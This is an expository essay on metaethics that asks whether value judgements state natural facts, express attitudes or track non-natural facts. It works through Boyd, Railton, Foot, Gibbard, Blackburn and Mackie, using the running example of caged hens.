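Step 4 is weaker still, because "good" and "N" could name one property, as "water" and "H₂O" name one substance. "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was once an open question too. The course notes from Pomona College add that scientists could even discover that water is not H₂O, but that possibility doesn't make "H₂O" a bad definition of water. So Moore can establish at most that "good" and "N" are different concepts. Expressivists instead conclude from the open question that calling a thing good adds an attitude to any description of it.

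Naturalists who give this reply still have to explain what would settle the question about "good". Chemists settled the question about water by finding out what the liquid in rivers and rain is made of.

### Boyd: goodness as a cluster of human goods

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, starts with a theory of how words refer to things. A word refers to a property if causal links between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For example, people may have rough ways of spotting instances of the property, or may defer to those who know more about it. Boyd says the property then *regulates* the use of the word. Speakers can be badly wrong about a property and still refer to it. Biologists before Darwin, for instance, were talking about species, although nearly all of them thought God had designed each one.

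Some of the properties that regulate how we use words have no simple formula like H₂O. Boyd's example is health. The features of a healthy body tend to occur together because some of them support others, or because the same processes maintain them all. Boyd calls this a homeostatic cluster. Medical researchers can discover which features belong in it, sometimes against everyone's expectations. In some borderline cases, there is no answer to whether a person is healthy.

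Boyd thinks goodness is like this. People have physical and medical needs, and probably also need friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and exercise. In moderation, the things that satisfy these needs support one another, and mutual respect, education and political democracy help hold them together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or the arrangements that unite them. Boyd compares moral choice to designing a car, where economy, comfort and performance compete, but a good engineer finds ways to have more of each.

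On this theory, people learn about goodness by observation, which includes observing themselves and sympathising with others. Historical events serve as experiments. For example, nobody could have understood what democracy does for human life before there were some limited democracies to observe.

Boyd's theory gets its terminal values from the claim that "good" refers to this cluster, a claim he calls a complex and controversial hypothesis. It is also awkward for Ruth, because the cluster consists of *human* goods, so as Boyd describes it, a hen's pain counts only if it affects people. Boyd could add animals' needs, and he has some reason to, since people do call cruelty to animals bad. But then he would have to show that these needs regulate how people use the word "good", and don't just arouse sympathy in people like Ruth.

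### Moral Twin Earth

The hardest test for Boyd adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a planet called Twin Earth, the inhabitants use the word "water" for the clear liquid in their rivers, which is a compound other than H₂O. If an Earthling says "water is H₂O" and a Twin Earthling says "water is not H₂O", both are right and they don't disagree, because they are talking about different liquids.

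The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a *Moral* Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good" as Earthlings do, to guide their choices and to praise and blame. But different properties regulate the word's use on the two planets. Suppose that on Earth the property is that of producing the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, as Väyrynen describes it in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, people apply "good" to options they can will as a universal law, and resent anyone who takes an option they cannot will as one.

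Now an Earthling says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it would not. On Boyd's theory, each may be speaking truly about a different property, like the two people talking about water. Yet they seem to disagree about what is good. The blog post *moral twin earth* (2011) argues that this contrast with water strongly suggests that moral words do not work like names for natural kinds.

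One reply draws on Boyd's claim that we recognise a foreign word as a moral one because people use it in discussing human goods and harms. If the Twin Earthlings' "good" has no such connection, it isn't a moral word, and the disagreement is only apparent. If it has one, the word may refer to the same cluster as ours, in which case the Twin Earthlings have a mistaken theory about it, like the biologists before Darwin. This reply answers loosely described versions of the case, but the difficulty returns if Horgan and Timmons stipulate that benefit and harm influence Twin usage a little and the universal-law test influences it far more.

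In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord changes the theory instead. Speakers defer to chemists about what water is, but nobody thinks we should defer to scientists about what "good" refers to. People revise their views about that as their moral theories change. Sayre-McCord suggests that moral words refer to the kinds that matter normatively, whether or not those kinds matter in causal explanations. People on the two planets could then be talking about the same thing and disagreeing about it. But a naturalist would have to say, in natural terms, what makes a kind matter normatively, and Moore could ask his question again about that.

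A third reply accepts the result. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson asks why a lack of disagreement should show that the two groups are not both stating truths independent of anyone's mind. Clarke-Doane, in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), agrees that it shouldn't, but points out that the two groups still clash over whether to kill the one. Williamson also suggests that one group's property might be more natural than the other's, meaning that it marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. If two communities used "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourites all happened to contain the same chemical element, nobody would conclude that this community had better taste.

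### Railton: what a better-informed self would want

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) begins with what is good *for* a person. People often want things that are bad for them, usually because they don't know enough. So Railton imagines a person, A, who is given full information about himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill in choosing means to ends. Railton calls this idealized version of A "A+". Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing A+ were about to take A's actual place.

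Lonnie is travelling abroad. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice, and that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear fluids would soon help him and even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so they are good for Lonnie even if he has little desire for them. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself doesn't determine what is good for Lonnie. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information because he already has it all, but more information might be very good for Lonnie.

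Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the fluids good for him, not the advice from Lonnie-Plus. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would give that advice. In Langton's terms, the adviser is an umpire, not a boss. These facts also explain what happens to people, as Harman demanded. For example, Tad, a traveller in the same state, drinks clear fluids and perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and we naturally say that Tad knew what was good for him.

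This works well for Lonnie because he craved milk mostly as a means to feeling better, and milk wouldn't help. Terminal values are harder. Suppose a pianist is choosing between performing and teaching, and wants each for its own sake. If she first vividly imagines every lonely hotel room, she may come to dread touring, but if she first imagines the concerts, the hotels may not put her off. Learning all the facts in one order might produce an adviser who favours performing, while learning them in another might produce one who favours teaching. Railton admits that he needs the order not to matter in the end, and calls this a big "if". He replies that we find definite answers when a person's beliefs change a little, and that a series of small changes might add up to full information. If several options still came out equally good, the pianist would have more than one best life. That is a fair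 reply to a tie, but it helps less if each adviser is sure that the other is wrong.

Different people's advisers can also want different things. Paul-Plus would know exactly what the hens feel, and might still not want Paul to care. Railton doesn't assume that everyone has the same fundamental interests. He allows that some people might need unpleasant things to flourish, and he would call those things morally bad without denying that they were good for the person. Since his theory concerns what is good *for* someone, advisers who want different things needn't contradict each other. But the theory also implies that terminal values come from how each person is made, so someone made differently would have a different good.

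Railton adds another standard for morality. An action is right to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it with full information, counting equally the interests of everyone it might affect. This gives Ruth an argument if the hens are among those who count, but Railton describes his point of view as impartial "yet human", so they may not be. He defends the standard as a recognisable idea of rightness that also helps to explain history, because societies that ignore a group's interests tend to run into unrest. Caged hens don't cause such unrest, so this evidence bears on them only weakly.

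### Foot and MacIntyre: being good of one's kind

In *Moral Arguments* (1958), the British philosopher Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to attack the idea that people may choose for themselves which facts support a value judgement. Behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house. "Rude" is a word of condemnation, but a person who admits that a guest gave this kind of offence can't deny that the guest was rude. Nor can anyone decide that walking slowly up to a front door is rude. They could say the words, but they wouldn't be *thinking* it rude. Foot thought the only way to avoid these limits was to reject the whole practice of calling things "rude" and "polite", in which case an argument about whether something is rude would never begin.

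Paul could take the same way out with "cruel". In her later book *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot turned to a kind of evaluation that depends less on whether people choose to take part in a practice. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots because of how oaks live, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective too. These judgements rest on facts about how a kind of living thing gets what it needs. By this standard, a hen whose bones break in a cage is doing badly as a hen, whatever anyone feels about it. Foot thought that human virtues have the same basis. For example, people depend on one another's promises, so something is wrong with a person who breaks them lightly.

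The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a related point in *After Virtue* (1981) about words for things with a function. The facts that a watch keeps terrible time and is too heavy to carry imply that it is a bad watch, because nobody can understand what a watch is without knowing roughly what a good one does. MacIntyre thought that ancient and medieval writers also understood "human being" as a word for something with a function, someone with roles to fill and an end to achieve. *The End of the Fact-Value Dichotomy* (Mete, 2022) likewise dates the split between facts and values to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when thinkers gave up the idea that nature has purposes.

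A watch's purpose comes from people who want to tell the time. A burglar might prefer a heavy watch for breaking windows, and would not be wrong about watches. Foot needs purposes that nobody supplies, and living things are the best place to look for them. But her argument depends on how well we understand how human beings are supposed to live. Humans have always been capable of both cruelty and kindness, and a biologist could explain how each helped our ancestors. Foot answered that she was asking what part a trait plays in the life of a kind of creature now, not why evolution favoured it. This helps, but people who disagree about how to live will probably also disagree about what a human life needs.

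Her view is hardest to defend against someone who accepts all of it and still asks, "Why should I be a good specimen?" The philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It learns that wolves need to hunt together, then wonders whether it could doze through the hunt and still take its share of the meat. Once the wolf can ask this, the fact that wolves need to hunt together no longer settles what it should do.

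Foot replied that the question assumes practical reason is a standard outside human goodness by which we can judge it. She thought that acting on good reasons is itself part of being a good human being, so we can't first work out what it is rational to do and then ask whether it is rational to be virtuous. On her view, someone who sees that a good person must do something, and asks for a reason to do it, is asking for a reason to do what there is reason to do. If her account of reason is right, the question no longer arises, but Paul will want to know why he should accept that account. It includes a terminal value as a premise, that what human beings need sets the standard for what each of them has reason to want.

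### Harris: the worst possible misery

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris argues in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can determine human values. He asks readers to imagine a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. If "bad" means anything, he says, this is bad, and every other situation is better. He reasons that how creatures feel depends on the laws of nature, so there are facts about which actions lead away from the worst misery, and science can study them.

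The premise that supplies the terminal value is that the worst misery for everyone is bad, which Harris takes to show that well-being is what matters. Hardly anyone will reject the first part, but it supports much less than he needs. Suppose a person ranks situations by adding up how well each creature fares, after multiplying by how much that creature counts:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here each *u* is a creature's well-being and each *w* is its weight. As long as no weight is negative and at least one is above zero, W is at its lowest when every creature is as miserable as it can be. This is true whether all the weights are equal or Paul gives every hen a weight of zero. Paul can therefore agree with Harris about the worst possible universe, because he and his friends are suffering in it, and still see nothing bad in the shed.

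Harris compares morality with medicine. Doctors can't prove to a determined sceptic that health is better than constant vomiting, but nobody thinks this makes medicine unscientific. He adds that science rests on values, such as respect for evidence. The comparison shows that a science can start from a value it doesn't prove, but not that the value is a scientific finding. When doctors disagree about what counts as health, they have to argue about that too.

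### Rand: life as the ultimate value

The novelist Ayn Rand, in "The Objectivist Ethics" (1961), tried to show that what is *of value* to people, which the writer George H. Smith explains as whatever promotes their welfare, has its source in life itself. In outline:

1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep.
2. Only a being that faces some alternative, with something to gain or lose, can have values.
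3. The basic alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it. An indestructible robot that nothing could harm or benefit would have no values.
4. So life makes values possible.
5. So an organism's own life is its ultimate value, and the standard for judging its other values.

Rand concluded that a living thing's nature determines what it ought to do. For a human being, she thought, that means living by reason and productive work, without sacrificing oneself to others or others to oneself.

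Robert Nozick objected in "On the Randian Argument" (1971) that the last step does not follow. Being alive may be necessary for having values, but something necessary for a valuable thing need not be valuable itself. A patient can't recover from an illness without having had it, but that is no reason to want the illness. The argument also doesn't show that life is the *ultimate* value. A woman may want to live mainly so that she can finish a book or see her children grow up. Nozick also asked why a person could not prefer to die, and why someone who lived well by exploiting others would be failing to value his own life.

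Defenders of Rand, including the philosophers Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen, reply that she meant living as the kind of being one is, not bare survival, so the book and the children are part of the life rather than rewards for staying alive. This answers the example of the mother, but it makes the argument depend on something like Foot's account of human needs, and the step from "life makes values possible" then adds little. In a later essay, Rand wrote that living is a person's basic choice, and that ethics is a guide to action for those who make it. On that view, the choice to live supplies the terminal value, and facts about human nature only determine how to carry out that choice.

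### Jackson's argument from supervenience

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), the philosopher Frank Jackson gives an argument that starts from supervenience and does not depend on any particular view of what is good.

Suppose, for example, that farms can differ only in whether the hens are in pain and whether the shed is red. That allows four kinds of farm, and by supervenience all farms of one kind must be equally good or bad. If the bad farms are those where the hens are in pain, then "bad" applies to exactly two kinds of farm, those with hens in pain and a red shed and those with hens in pain and a shed that is not red. This description contains no value words. If the bad farms were instead those with red sheds, a different description without value words would apply to exactly those farms.

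Real situations differ in countless ways, so the full description would be endlessly long, but Jackson thinks it would still pick out a property. Badness and this descriptive property would occur together in every possible situation. Jackson holds that two properties for which this is true are the same property, so he concludes that badness is a descriptive property.

Critics mostly attack the last step. A triangle with equal sides must have equal angles, and vice versa, yet these seem to be different features. Jackson answers that they are one feature described in two ways. A non-naturalist can accept that the long description applies to all and only bad things, but deny that being bad is the same as fitting that description. Supervenience may also need explaining. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, argue that nobody should accept a link between natural facts and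 values as basic. They think philosophers can explain how mental facts depend on physical ones, and they challenge moral realists to do the same for value.

Even if Jackson is right, his argument doesn't favour Ruth. It shows that badness is *some* descriptive property, but not which one, so it would also fit Paul's opinions, with a different list of bad farms. Jackson picks out the right property by looking to the moral beliefs that people would reach after long criticism and reflection, but it is a further question whether those people would condemn the shed.

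### Would such a fact bind Paul?

Suppose a naturalist has identified badness and shown that the shed has it. Paul checks the evidence and agrees. He could still say he doesn't care and ask whether he has any reason to.

Boyd grants that Paul might have no reason to care. An intelligent alien could understand all the facts about goodness and be indifferent to them, and Boyd sees no way to rule out a human like that. He thinks such a person usually has trouble perceiving moral facts, because the sympathy that moves most of us to help others is also how we notice what they need. But he admits that some con artists may read people well without sympathy. Paul would be like them, since he knows just what the hens feel.

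Railton also accepts that moral requirements need not give every rational agent a reason to obey them. His version of Hume's knave understands justice perfectly and thinks it as real as wealth, but says "Yes, my attitude is unjust" and "But what is that to me?" Railton denies that this indifference excuses him. By the standards of logic, anyone who holds contradictory beliefs is at fault, even if the only contradiction concerns two half-forgotten acquaintances and the person has no good reason to spend a week hunting for it. A moral standard can likewise apply to the knave without giving him a reason to meet it. Bernard Williams's view of reasons would also leave Paul without one unless something he already cares about supplied it, but Williams drew sharper conclusions from the same thought.

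So a natural fact could bind Paul as the rules of logic bind a careless thinker. He would be acting badly even if he said "I don't mind." But an objectively grounded value needs a justification that holds for Paul too, and Boyd and Railton don't claim to provide one. Foot does, but her justification works only for those who accept her view of what reason is.

Clarke-Doane thinks the problem is deeper than indifference. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know everything that people ought to do, and everything that they *ought-twin* to do, as Twin Earthlings use the word, and still wonder what to do. If the visitor ought to kill one person to save five, but ought-twin not to, adding that one ought to follow the first standard doesn't help, because one also ought-twin to follow the second. This is Moore's open question in a new form, and Clarke-Doane argues that it arises for non-natural facts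 as much as for natural ones. He thinks the only people who escape it are those who hold that settling what one ought to do is already deciding what to do, rather than discovering a fact about the options.

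## Do value judgements state facts or express attitudes?

Expressivists think that judging what one ought to do is itself a decision, or something like one. On their view, when Ruth concludes that the farm ought to close, she has come to oppose it, or has decided to close it if the choice is ever hers, rather than discovered a further fact about it.

This lets expressivists reject both "values are objective facts" and "values are nothing", since both assume that value judgements are attempts to describe something. Suppose Ruth reads a bus timetable and decides to catch the 8.15. The timetable doesn't list which bus she should catch, but nobody thinks it is incomplete, because her decision isn't a description of the bus. Expressivists think a full description of the shed can likewise leave out values without being incomplete. It is a fact about Ruth that she opposes the farm, but her opposition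 doesn't describe anything. Error theorists, by contrast, think she is trying to describe something that isn't there.

### Expressing an attitude and reporting one

Expressivism differs from a simple form of subjectivism, which holds that when Ruth says "the farm is terrible", she means "I dislike the farm". On that view, her judgement is a report about herself, and it is true as long as she dislikes the farm.

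A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), used boredom to distinguish the view that value judgements report the speaker's attitudes from the view that they express them. A man who says he is bored makes a statement, which might be false. He can also show his boredom by his tone and gestures while talking about something else, and a bored tone is neither true nor false. Suppose Ruth says that tolerance is a virtue and someone answers, "You don't approve of it." If she was reporting her approval, the answer contradicts her. Ayer thought there was no contradiction, because she was expressing her approval without making any claim about it.

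### Ayer, Stevenson and Hare

Ayer's view is called emotivism. He held that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience could count for or against it, and he could find no observation that would test a basic value judgement. He also agreed with Moore that no natural description means the same as a value word. He concluded that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. The word "wrongly" expresses the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would. Ethical words also prompt people to act, so "It is your duty to tell the truth" works much like a command.

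The difficulty is that people seem to contradict one another about values, whereas two people who express different feelings do not. Ayer accepted this and denied that anyone really disputes about value. He thought that people who seem to do so are arguing about facts, such as someone's motives or the effects of an action. If an opponent accepts all the facts and still disagrees, he wrote, we say he has a distorted moral sense and "finally resort to mere abuse". Ruth and Paul agree on the facts from the start, so on Ayer's view they have no dispute. Yet it is hard to believe that they don't disagree when she wants the farm closed and he would leave it open.

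In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson explained what kind of disagreement this could be. He describes two people planning an evening out, one of whom wants to go to the cinema and the other to a symphony concert. They may share all the same beliefs, but each is trying to change what the other wants. Stevenson called this "disagreement in interest", and later "disagreement in attitude". It occurs when one person favours something, another is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. The person who prefers the cinema may mention that Greta Garbo is in the film, hoping this will make the other want to see it. Stevenson thought that people give reasons for value judgements in the same way, and that they use such judgements mainly to influence attitudes, whereas older views treated the judgements as descriptions.

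One of Stevenson's examples is very similar to the factory farm case. A sympathetic person and a cold one argue about whether a public dole would be good, and they still disagree after discovering all its consequences. Stevenson says no rational method could settle this, although the sympathetic person might describe the sufferings of the poor movingly enough that the cold one comes to share the sympathy. Ruth has no further evidence to offer Paul, but she could also try to change his feelings, by taking him back to the shed and making him look longer.

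This explains how Ruth and Paul can disagree without disagreeing about a fact, but it leaves three problems:

- A doctored photograph might move Paul as well as an honest one. Stevenson can disapprove of the trick, but his account of reasons doesn't explain why it is a worse reason.
- Ruth can disagree with a farmer who died in 1890, although she can't hope to change his attitude.
- Paul isn't *against* ending the suffering. He is indifferent to it, so Stevenson's definition fits their quarrel over the farm better than their difference over the suffering itself.

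According to the New World Encyclopedia, the British philosopher R. M. Hare wrote *The Language of Morals* (1952) to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged. Hare's view, prescriptivism, is that moral judgements are prescriptions, which guide action as commands do. He pointed out that commands have logical relations. For example, "Let out every injured hen" and "That hen is injured" together imply "Let out that hen". In *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, Pigden supplies a definition of this kind of implication, which Hare's work lacked, with help from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. Roughly, a command follows from others if, in the circumstances, nobody could obey the others without also obeying it.

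Hare added that moral prescriptions are universal. Anyone who says what ought to happen in one situation must prescribe the same for every situation like it, whoever is in it. If Paul says the farm ought to stay open, he must also prescribe that it stay open even if he were one of the hens. Most people could not sincerely prescribe that, which gives Ruth an argument that doesn't depend on stirring Paul's feelings.

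But Paul has two ways out. He can accept the cage for himself in the imagined case, or he can stop making "ought" judgements and go on buying the eggs. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagined someone who takes the first way out, a Nazi who sincerely wants to be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare called such people fanatics and thought them rare, but he admitted they were consistent.

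### Getting your little brother to do it

In *Assertion* (1965), the British philosopher Peter Geach argued that all theories of this type fail to explain a simple piece of reasoning. A father might say:

1. If it is bad to do something, it is bad to get your little brother to do it.
2. It is bad to torment the cat.
3. So it is bad to get your little brother to torment the cat.

The argument is plainly valid, but only if "bad" means the same thing throughout. The argument "Sam is at the bank. If Sam is at the bank, his feet are wet. So his feet are wet" fails if the first "bank" is a lender and the second is a riverbank.

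When the father says that tormenting the cat is bad, he condemns it. But he condemns nothing in the "if" clause of the first premise, and someone who saw no harm in tormenting cats could accept that premise. So if "bad" gets its meaning from the act of condemning, it can't have that meaning in the "if" clause, and the argument is no better than the one about Sam. Later writers usually use lying as the example. "Lying is wrong" must mean the same by itself as it does in "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong."

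Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem because Geach took the underlying point from the German logician Gottlob Frege. A thought has the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. "If there are canals on Mars, then Mars is inhabited" doesn't assert that there are canals, yet "there are canals on Mars" keeps its ordinary meaning. Woods explains in *The Frege-Geach Problem* that the difficulty arises for any theory that derives a sentence's content from its force, meaning what a speaker does with it. A command such as "Don't torment the cat" can't even follow "if", and Geach found nothing in Hare's logic of commands that covered the father's argument, though he credited Hare with trying to explain how condemnations could serve as premises.

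*How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* (Schroeder, 2008) explains the reply Hare gave in 1970. "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same in both. Likewise, "lying is wrong" might express one state of mind by itself and contribute to a different one inside a longer sentence, without changing its meaning. This answers the charge of ambiguity, provided expressivists can say how the state of mind a whole sentence expresses depends on its parts. They must also explain why someone who accepts the father's premises and rejects his conclusion is inconsistent.

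### Gibbard's worlds and plans

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) that to think something is the thing to do is to plan to do it. People can make plans for situations they will never be in, so Ruth can plan what to do if she is the owner of the farm.

Gibbard then imagines someone whose mind is completely made up. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, describes this as a "hyperstate", which includes a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every possible contingency. Each such state pairs a way the world might be with a complete plan. If we consider only whether the hens are in pain and what to do as the owner, there are four pairs:

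| Pair | Are the hens in pain? | Plan for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Close the farm |
| B | Yes | Keep it open |
| C | No | Close the farm |
| D | No | Keep it open |

Accepting a sentence means ruling out some of these pairs. "The hens are in pain" rules out C and D. "The farm ought to close" rules out B and D. "If the hens are in pain, the farm ought to close" rules out only B. Someone who accepts the first and third sentences is left with only A, where the plan is to close the farm. If that person also denied that the farm ought to close, no pair would be left, so the argument is valid. "The farm ought to close" contributes the same two pairs, A and C, whether it stands alone or is part of the conditional.

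Geach's argument works in the same way if "bad" marks what to avoid. There are four possible plans: to avoid both tormenting the cat and getting your brother to do it, to avoid only the first, to avoid only the second, or to avoid neither. The second premise leaves the two plans on which you avoid tormenting the cat. The first premise rules out avoiding only that, so the plan to avoid both is the one that remains.

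Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans resemble Russell's models, in which the facts stay the same while the ideal worlds vary. Gibbard's distinctive claim is that the varying element is a plan, whereas a realist might say it is the truth about what is ideal. The logic works on either interpretation, but Gibbard still has to show that plans conflict in the way the logic requires.

### The trouble with "not"

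The four pairs fail to distinguish two different judgements. "It is not the case that the farm ought to close" and "The farm ought to stay open" both leave B and D, but someone who thinks the owner may do either would accept only the first. Schroeder finds this fault in Gibbard's own theory, where everyone with a complete plan has decided for or against each action. The philosopher James Dreier proposed adding plans on which the person is indifferent, which is different from being undecided. This adds two pairs, one for each answer about the hens. "It is not the case that the farm ought to close" then leaves four pairs, and "The farm ought to stay open" still leaves two.

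The philosopher Nicholas Unwin had shown why "not" is a deeper problem for expressivists. Schroeder explains it by comparing what someone thinks with the attitude that is supposed to constitute the thought. Here is the comparison with Ruth and eggs:

| What Ruth thinks | Her attitude |
|---|---|
| Ruth thinks that buying eggs is wrong. | Ruth disapproves of buying eggs. |
| Ruth does not think that buying eggs is wrong. | Ruth does not disapprove of buying eggs. |
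| Ruth thinks that buying eggs is not wrong. | ? |
| Ruth thinks that not buying eggs is wrong. | Ruth disapproves of not buying eggs. |

The left side has three places for "not" and the right side has only two. Disapproval of something else can't make up for the missing place. Suppose "Buying eggs is not wrong" expressed disapproval of something incompatible with buying eggs, and "Not buying eggs is not wrong" expressed disapproval of something incompatible with not buying them. Those two things would be incompatible with each other, so the judgements would clash. But they don't, since buying eggs may be optional.

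Expressivists usually fill the gap with another attitude, "tolerance". They then need to explain why disapproving of a thing is inconsistent with tolerating it. Intending to go out clashes with intending to stay in because both are the same attitude, directed at incompatible actions. But disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes towards one thing, and Schroeder complains that expressivists simply assume they clash. Dreier's extra pairs don't help. An owner can't carry out both a plan to close the farm and a plan to keep it open, but an indifferent owner can close it without going against that indifference. Stevenson left the same gap between Ruth's opposition to the suffering and Paul's indifference to it.

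Schroeder's own solution splits disapproval into a general attitude of "being for" something and the thing it is for. To disapprove of buying eggs is to be *for blaming* people for it, and to tolerate it is to be *for not blaming* them. These attitudes now conflict in the way intentions do, and "not" has a third possible position, before "blaming". The solution runs into difficulty with sentences such as "Buying eggs is wrong and grass is green". Schroeder concludes that all sentences must express being for something if we are to explain how these mixed sentences can conflict with both moral and factual ones. The belief that grass is green would then also have to be a practical attitude, which is a lot to accept for the sake of an account of "wrong".

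Others think expressivists can avoid this drawback. Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, take the clash between assent and dissent as basic. They argue that this explains at least as much as Schroeder's approach, which has to assume that being for two incompatible things is inconsistent. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* traces the difficulty to a hidden structure of "every" and "some" in words like "required" and "permitted", and argues that "good" lacks this structure in some contexts. Both replies weaken Schroeder's claim that only one solution is possible. But realists can still explain that two contradictory beliefs clash because they can't both be true, and expressivism would be better if it could also explain why opposition and indifference clash.

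### Earning the right to say "whatever anyone thinks"

Besides saying that cruelty is wrong, Ruth says that this is *true*, that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, and that she might be mistaken about some moral questions. Ayer's theory could not accommodate these further claims. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks expressivists can justify making them, starting from attitudes alone, a project he calls quasi-realism.

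Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, describes two steps. The first is to treat the realist-sounding claims as expressing further attitudes:

- "Cruelty would be wrong even if we didn't think so" can express disapproval of cruelty in situations where nobody disapproves of it.
- "I might be mistaken about what is wrong" can express approval of being willing to revise one's attitudes when new information comes in.
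- "If one person thinks a thing right and another thinks it wrong, at least one is mistaken" can express disapproval of people responding to the same facts with opposite attitudes.

The other step is to adopt a minimal theory of truth, on which calling a sentence true expresses the same state of mind as the sentence itself. If Ruth may say "Cruelty is wrong", she may also say "It is true that cruelty is wrong" and call this a belief. When she adds "whatever anyone thinks", she is expressing her present opposition to cruelty, even in an imagined world where she has come to enjoy it, rather than predicting her own attitudes.

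If this works, it is hard to say what a realist believes that Blackburn doesn't. One answer is that a realist explains the meaning of "cruelty is wrong" by what the belief is about, while an expressivist explains it by the attitude the sentence expresses. Streumer doubts that this difference matters much. He starts with a crude realism on which "wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by whoever is assessing the judgement, and shows that its defenders can copy Blackburn's steps. They can treat "wrong even if we didn't think so" as ascribing a more complicated property, which depends on whether the assessor disapproves of doing the thing in a situation where nobody disapproves of it.

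Streumer then imagines two communities whose members have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and call the same ones true. Expressivism is correct about one community and the copied view about the other. He can't think of any way for the members to find out which community they belong to. If he is right, the contrast between expressing and reporting, which seemed sharp in Ayer's example, matters much less once both views are fully developed. Defenders of the copied view still have much less of the Frege-Geach problem to solve, because their view treats moral judgements as beliefs.

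Streumer thinks a more important question separates both views from robust realism, which holds that some value properties are not descriptive. On both views, Ruth's judgement is correct when she assesses it and Paul's is correct when he assesses it. A robust realist says the two judgements cannot both be correct, even when each person assesses their own.

### Can Ruth say that Paul is mistaken?

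A quasi-realist can say that Paul is mistaken, and Ruth can add that he would be mistaken even if she came to agree with him. But Paul can use the same theory to say that Ruth is mistaken, and the theory gives no reason to favour either of them. Blackburn would answer that there is no neutral standpoint from which to ask who is right. To ask whether Paul is mistaken is to ask whether the suffering is bad, and Ruth has already judged that it is.

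This is consistent, but it doesn't identify any error in Paul's thinking. The attitude behind "I might be mistaken" concerned new information, and Paul has all the information. On Blackburn's broader account, to worry that I am mistaken is to worry that some improvement in my outlook would change my mind. The philosopher Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this treats the speaker as a special case. Ruth can suppose that Paul's indifference would survive every change Paul counted as an improvement, and still call it wrong. She can't do the same with her own attitudes, because on this account an attitude of hers that would survive every improvement isn't mistaken. She could reply that surviving improvement is only her best test of an attitude, but then she would need another account of what she is worried about.

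Realists also have difficulty saying that Paul is mistaken. Matti Eklund argues in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) that rival concepts like "ought-twin" pose a problem for "ardent realism", roughly the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting and valuing. If Paul guides his life by "bad-twin", which doesn't apply to the hens' suffering, he and Ruth might both be speaking truly. An ardent realist must then explain why reality favours "bad" over "bad-twin".

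Gibbard can avoid that problem, because if Ruth and Paul both use their words to settle what to do, their plans conflict whatever properties the words pick out. But when Ruth says that Paul has reason to care about the hens, she expresses her plan for what to care about if she were in his position, and Paul can fully understand her while keeping his own plan.

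## Are there value facts beyond nature, and could we know them?

Non-naturalists think the hens' suffering gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, and that this is a fact no scientist could have found. They think Ruth has noticed this fact and Paul has missed it. Error theorists think there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie made the best-known case for this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), which opens with the claim that there are no objective values.

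R. M. Hare doubted that there was a real dispute over whether objective values exist. He imagined two worlds in which people go on caring about the same things, one with objective values built into it and one in which those values have been annihilated, and he could see no difference between them. Mackie replied that only in the world with objective values does something back up people's concerns. People would also come to care about new things differently in the two worlds. If the badness of suffering were part of the world, Paul could start to care about the hens by finding something out, whereas otherwise he would have to develop a new feeling.

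### The argument from relativity

Mackie's argument from relativity starts from moral disagreement:

1. Moral codes vary greatly between societies, and many moral disagreements never end.
2. The best explanation is that people's moral views reflect their ways of life, not better or worse perceptions of objective values.
3. So we have reason to doubt that there are objective values.

Mackie thought it much more likely, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously than that one society can see moral facts about marriage that another can't. Scientists disagree too, but their mistakes have more obvious consequences than a society's mistakes about marriage, and this pushes them to converge. Pomona College's *Cognitivist Error Theory* (2019) points out that an aeroplane won't fly unless its designers get the physics right, whatever they believed to begin with.

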